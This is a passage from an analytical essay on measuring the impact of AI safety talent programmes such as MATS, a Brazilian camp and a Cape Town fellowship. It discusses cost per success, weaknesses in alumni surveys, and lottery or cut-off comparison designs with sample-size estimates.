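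Two successes are also far too few to estimate the camp's usual success rate precisely. The observed rate was 8.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 27%. If the true rate were about 1%, a camp of 24 people would produce two or more successes about once in 40 tries. If the true rate were 27%, it would produce two or fewer about as often.

| Share caused by the camp (*c*) | If the true success rate is 27% | If it is 8.3%, as observed | If it is about 1% |
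|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, no adjustment | $9,400 | $30,500 | $250,000 |
| 82%, alumni's own guesses | $11,500 | $37,200 | $300,000 |
| 38%, as at AI Safety Camp | $25,000 | $80,000 | $650,000 |
| 10%, as assumed for BlueDot | $94,000 | $305,000 | $2.5 million |

The lowest figure in the table is less than a typical fellowship stipend, and the highest would pay for about 40 more camps, so on these data the programme could have been a bargain or a serious waste of money.

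The cost per success also depends on which outcomes count as success. Two other participants worked on evaluations for the UK's AI Security Institute, and counting them would halve the unadjusted cost to $15,250. Counting only people who get an offer, rather than everyone who reaches a later stage, would raise it. If one in three people at that stage gets an offer, the unadjusted cost per offer is about $91,500. Organisers should choose the measure before seeing the results, because the choice can change the apparent cost sixfold.

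The Cape Town programme's budget of $20,500 per fellow should be compared with Condor's cost of $2,542 per participant, not its $30,500 per success. Cape Town would match Condor's cost per success only if about two thirds of its fellows succeeded. Even then, "success" would mean something different, because people who had beaten 99 other applicants could probably have reached the later stages of another selection process before they arrived.

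The two costs may also need to be added together. If a Condor alumnus wins a place on a programme like Cape Town's, another donor pays $20,500 more before that person is ready for a research job.

### What hub programmes know about their alumni

MATS publishes more about its alumni than most programmes. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four cohorts, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, but only 49% had a job or internship in the field. The other 29% were working independently, some of them on short grants.

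A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, 56 of whom reported doing alignment research. The true share doing alignment research would be 36% if none of the non-respondents were doing it and 90% if all of them were. It is probably somewhere in the middle, but we can't estimate it more precisely from the survey.

In the survey, 78% of respondents also said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The combined figure doesn't show how many gave each answer, which matters because "possibly" can mean a one-in-ten chance.

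Another 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks such motivated people would probably have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects participants rather than how much it helps them. That is a fair worry, but people may also be willing to work unpaid because they expect the training to make a big difference. In a regional programme, answers to the same question would partly depend on whether people had savings.

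Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Speed is a legitimate aim, especially for donors who expect advanced AI soon, but it is worth less than adding a whole career to the field and should be measured separately.

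A later survey by MATS (2026) received 123 replies in the third quarter of 2025. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and treats the results as an upper bound. Some of the coding also looks doubtful, because 94% of respondents in the newest cohort were recorded as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab. These categories must overlap heavily or contain errors.

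The answers about how MATS helped are more useful. Respondents most often mentioned research or technical skill (32), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). A new skill adds something to the field, while a stronger CV may just move its owner ahead of an equally good candidate. But a mentor's reference may help a researcher in Nairobi more, because some employers find their other credentials hard to judge.

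Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* uses LinkedIn instead of surveys. Clay examined 647 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that about 80% were still working in AI safety, which several readers found surprisingly high. He calls the result "directional" because he used AI tools to extract the data and had no formal definition of AI safety work.

The 80% figure has other weaknesses. The sample includes people who were still in a fellowship, and 11% of the 647 did another one afterwards, so some of those "working in AI safety" may still have been training. People who leave a field also have less reason to list a fellowship in it, so the sample may undercount them. If the profiles cover between a third and a half of all fellows, and everyone missing has left, the true share could be as low as 27 to 40%. Clay calls the effect of the fellowships themselves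 the "Golden Egg" and leaves measuring it to others.

Of Condor's Brazilian alumni, 4% held AI safety positions. Neither source provides a benchmark for that figure, because Condor admitted newcomers, while MATS picks people who are nearly ready for a research job.

### Programmes that used a comparison group

Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, mostly in the hubs or online. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort started. After the audit appeared, ML4Good published its own impact assessment and said it would aim to follow rejected applicants from its next cohort.

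Outside the 17, the evidence is a little better. Impact Academy's survey of rejected applicants was flawed but close to the right design. Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity, went further and ran two randomised trials, reported in *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions*. It invited about half of the 321 applicants for an online course to enrol and sent the rest an apology. It did the same with 134 applicants for a one-hour careers call.

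Both services seemed to help after six months, but more people in the control groups did not complete the second survey. The people who answered in each group might therefore have differed in ways that had nothing to do with the services. When Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data, the effects were of similar size but none was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also checked LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after people applied, which did not require them to answer a survey. The results looked promising, but few people change jobs that quickly.

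The closest African example has nothing to do with AI safety. Malengo helps school leavers from poor Ugandan households to study in Germany, and independent academics are running a randomised trial of it. Haushofer and Nerland (2025), in *Malengo Impact Model Update, Fall 2025*, report early results for 318 applicants, 157 of them in the programme. The researchers managed to survey 81%. After about a year in Germany, students were earning $843 a month more from work than the control group, whose average was $312. (Both figures adjust for purchasing power.)

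A fellowship couldn't simply copy Malengo's measures, because a higher income in Leipzig isn't a contribution to a field. But the trial shows that a programme for young Africans can choose people at random and keep track of most of them across two continents. The researchers also survey parents, siblings and friends in Uganda, and have found no evidence of harm to them so far. A fellowship worried about brain drain could similarly survey its fellows' old departments.

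Kabakoo, a West African training programme, compares its learners with people it has recruited and screened but not yet taught. It has followed some of them for up to 32 months. Applicants may accept a wait more easily than a refusal, because they can still join later. But a fellowship that promised a place the following year to applicants who narrowly missed selection could use them as an untaught comparison group for only one year, which is too short to judge careers.

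No regional fellowship in effective altruism or AI safety seems to have run a randomised trial or a proper comparison around its admission cut-off.

### A test that regional programmes could run

A small programme's best option is probably to fill its last few places by lottery. Suppose there are 12 places. The mentors first choose the six people they are sure about. The organisers then list the next 18 who meet the standard and draw six at random. The six drawn and the 12 not drawn differ only by chance, so any large difference in their later careers is probably due to the fellowship.

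Kidd objected to choosing MATS fellows at random. Mentors volunteer their time and want to pick whom they work with, and he thinks there may be so few years before very advanced AI that every cohort matters. These are good reasons not to randomise the whole intake, but they matter less for the last few places. Someone else thought it unfair that a strong applicant could lose a place by chance. Announcing the lottery in advance would help, and applicants who lost the draw could receive a certificate showing employers that they had also met the standard.

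A lottery is also less arbitrary than it sounds, because application scores often can't distinguish between applicants near the cutoff. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reached that conclusion about an introductory course. Critics replied that scores may look useless when an analysis includes only people who scored well enough to get in. The organisers answered that they had rejected hardly anyone in some rounds.

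Large programmes can also use records they already hold to compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. Economists often study universities this way. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024) used admission cut-offs at 35 public universities in Texas, and found that students who only just got in were 12 percentage points more likely to earn a bachelor's degree than those who just missed, and eventually earned 8% more.

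Fellowships rarely have such clean cut-offs. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* (2026) reports that mentors ranked eight people from a group of 14 who had scored too low to advance in the normal way. Rejected applicants also reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that about 26% of applicants for the summer 2026 cohort had applied before. An evaluator should keep people who later get in with their original group and record the later admission. Moving them would make the rejected group look worse by removing its most persistent members.

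**How many people it would take.** Let *p₁* be the share of the comparison group doing relevant work after three years, and *p₂* the share of fellows. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

people. If the fellowship raised the share from 20% to 30%, that would be 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 291.

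| Without the fellowship | With it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 79 |
| 20% | 30% | 291 |
| 10% | 20% | 197 |
| 10% | 15% | 683 |

Comparing 24 participants with 24 near misses from a single camp could reliably detect only a rise from 20% to about 57%, which is a large effect to expect from one week. The Cape Town fellowship, with ten places a year, would take nearly three decades to enrol enough people to detect a rise from 20% to 30%. A cut-off comparison needs roughly three or four times as many people as a lottery, so it suits a larger programme like MATS better than a small one like ILINA.

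Pooling several programmes makes the lottery practical. With two near misses for every fellow, detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes about 63 fellows and 126 near misses. If six programmes each filled six places a year by lottery for two years, they would have 72 fellows and 144 near misses, which would still be enough if they lost track of about one in eight. Paying everyone $50 for each of three yearly surveys would cost about $32,000, less than the cost of two places in Cape Town.

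Even that study could miss effects worth paying for. If a camp cost $2,542 per participant and raised the chance of a valuable career by two percentage points, each extra career would cost about $127,000, which some donors would accept. A study would need thousands of people to detect an effect that small. For short camps, it may be better to measure an earlier outcome, such as whether people apply for a longer programme within a year.

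A lottery can also exaggerate a fellowship's benefit where jobs are scarce. For example, one research post might open in Accra, with a fellow and an applicant who narrowly missed a place equally suited to it. Each would have had an even chance without the fellowship. If the fellowship ensures that the fellow gets the post, the trial will record one success and one failure, but Ghana will have no more researchers than it would have had anyway. Evaluators therefore still need to ask employers about the runner-up, as in an ordinary evaluation.

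Someone who has worked with ML4Good commented that the best three people in a cohort may often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that a lottery for the last places would not measure the programme's effect on them. Thomas-Walters replied that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Her reply is convincing for an exceptional applicant in London, but less so for one in Lusaka, who may have no other offer. Programmes could ask everyone they accept what other offers they have, and track what top candidates who decline go on to do.

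Before the draw, the programmes should publish the main outcome they will measure, perhaps whether each applicant has at least half-time paid work in the field three years after the decision. Someone who doesn't know who got in should then look up each applicant's job, so that organisers don't assess their own fellows. Thomas-Walters recommends a box on the application form where people can agree to this use of their data. Past applicants weren't offered one, so a study of old records would need fresh consent or a documented legal justification.

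To record region, the form should ask applicants where they hold citizenship, where they went to school and where they live now, and the yearly survey should ask again where they live and work. MATS already tracks its applicants' gender, race, education and current student status, for example in its analysis of how the pool has changed, so a few more questions would add little work. The answers would let an evaluator distinguish a programme that found new researchers in Kenya from one that helped Kenyans already in Boston.
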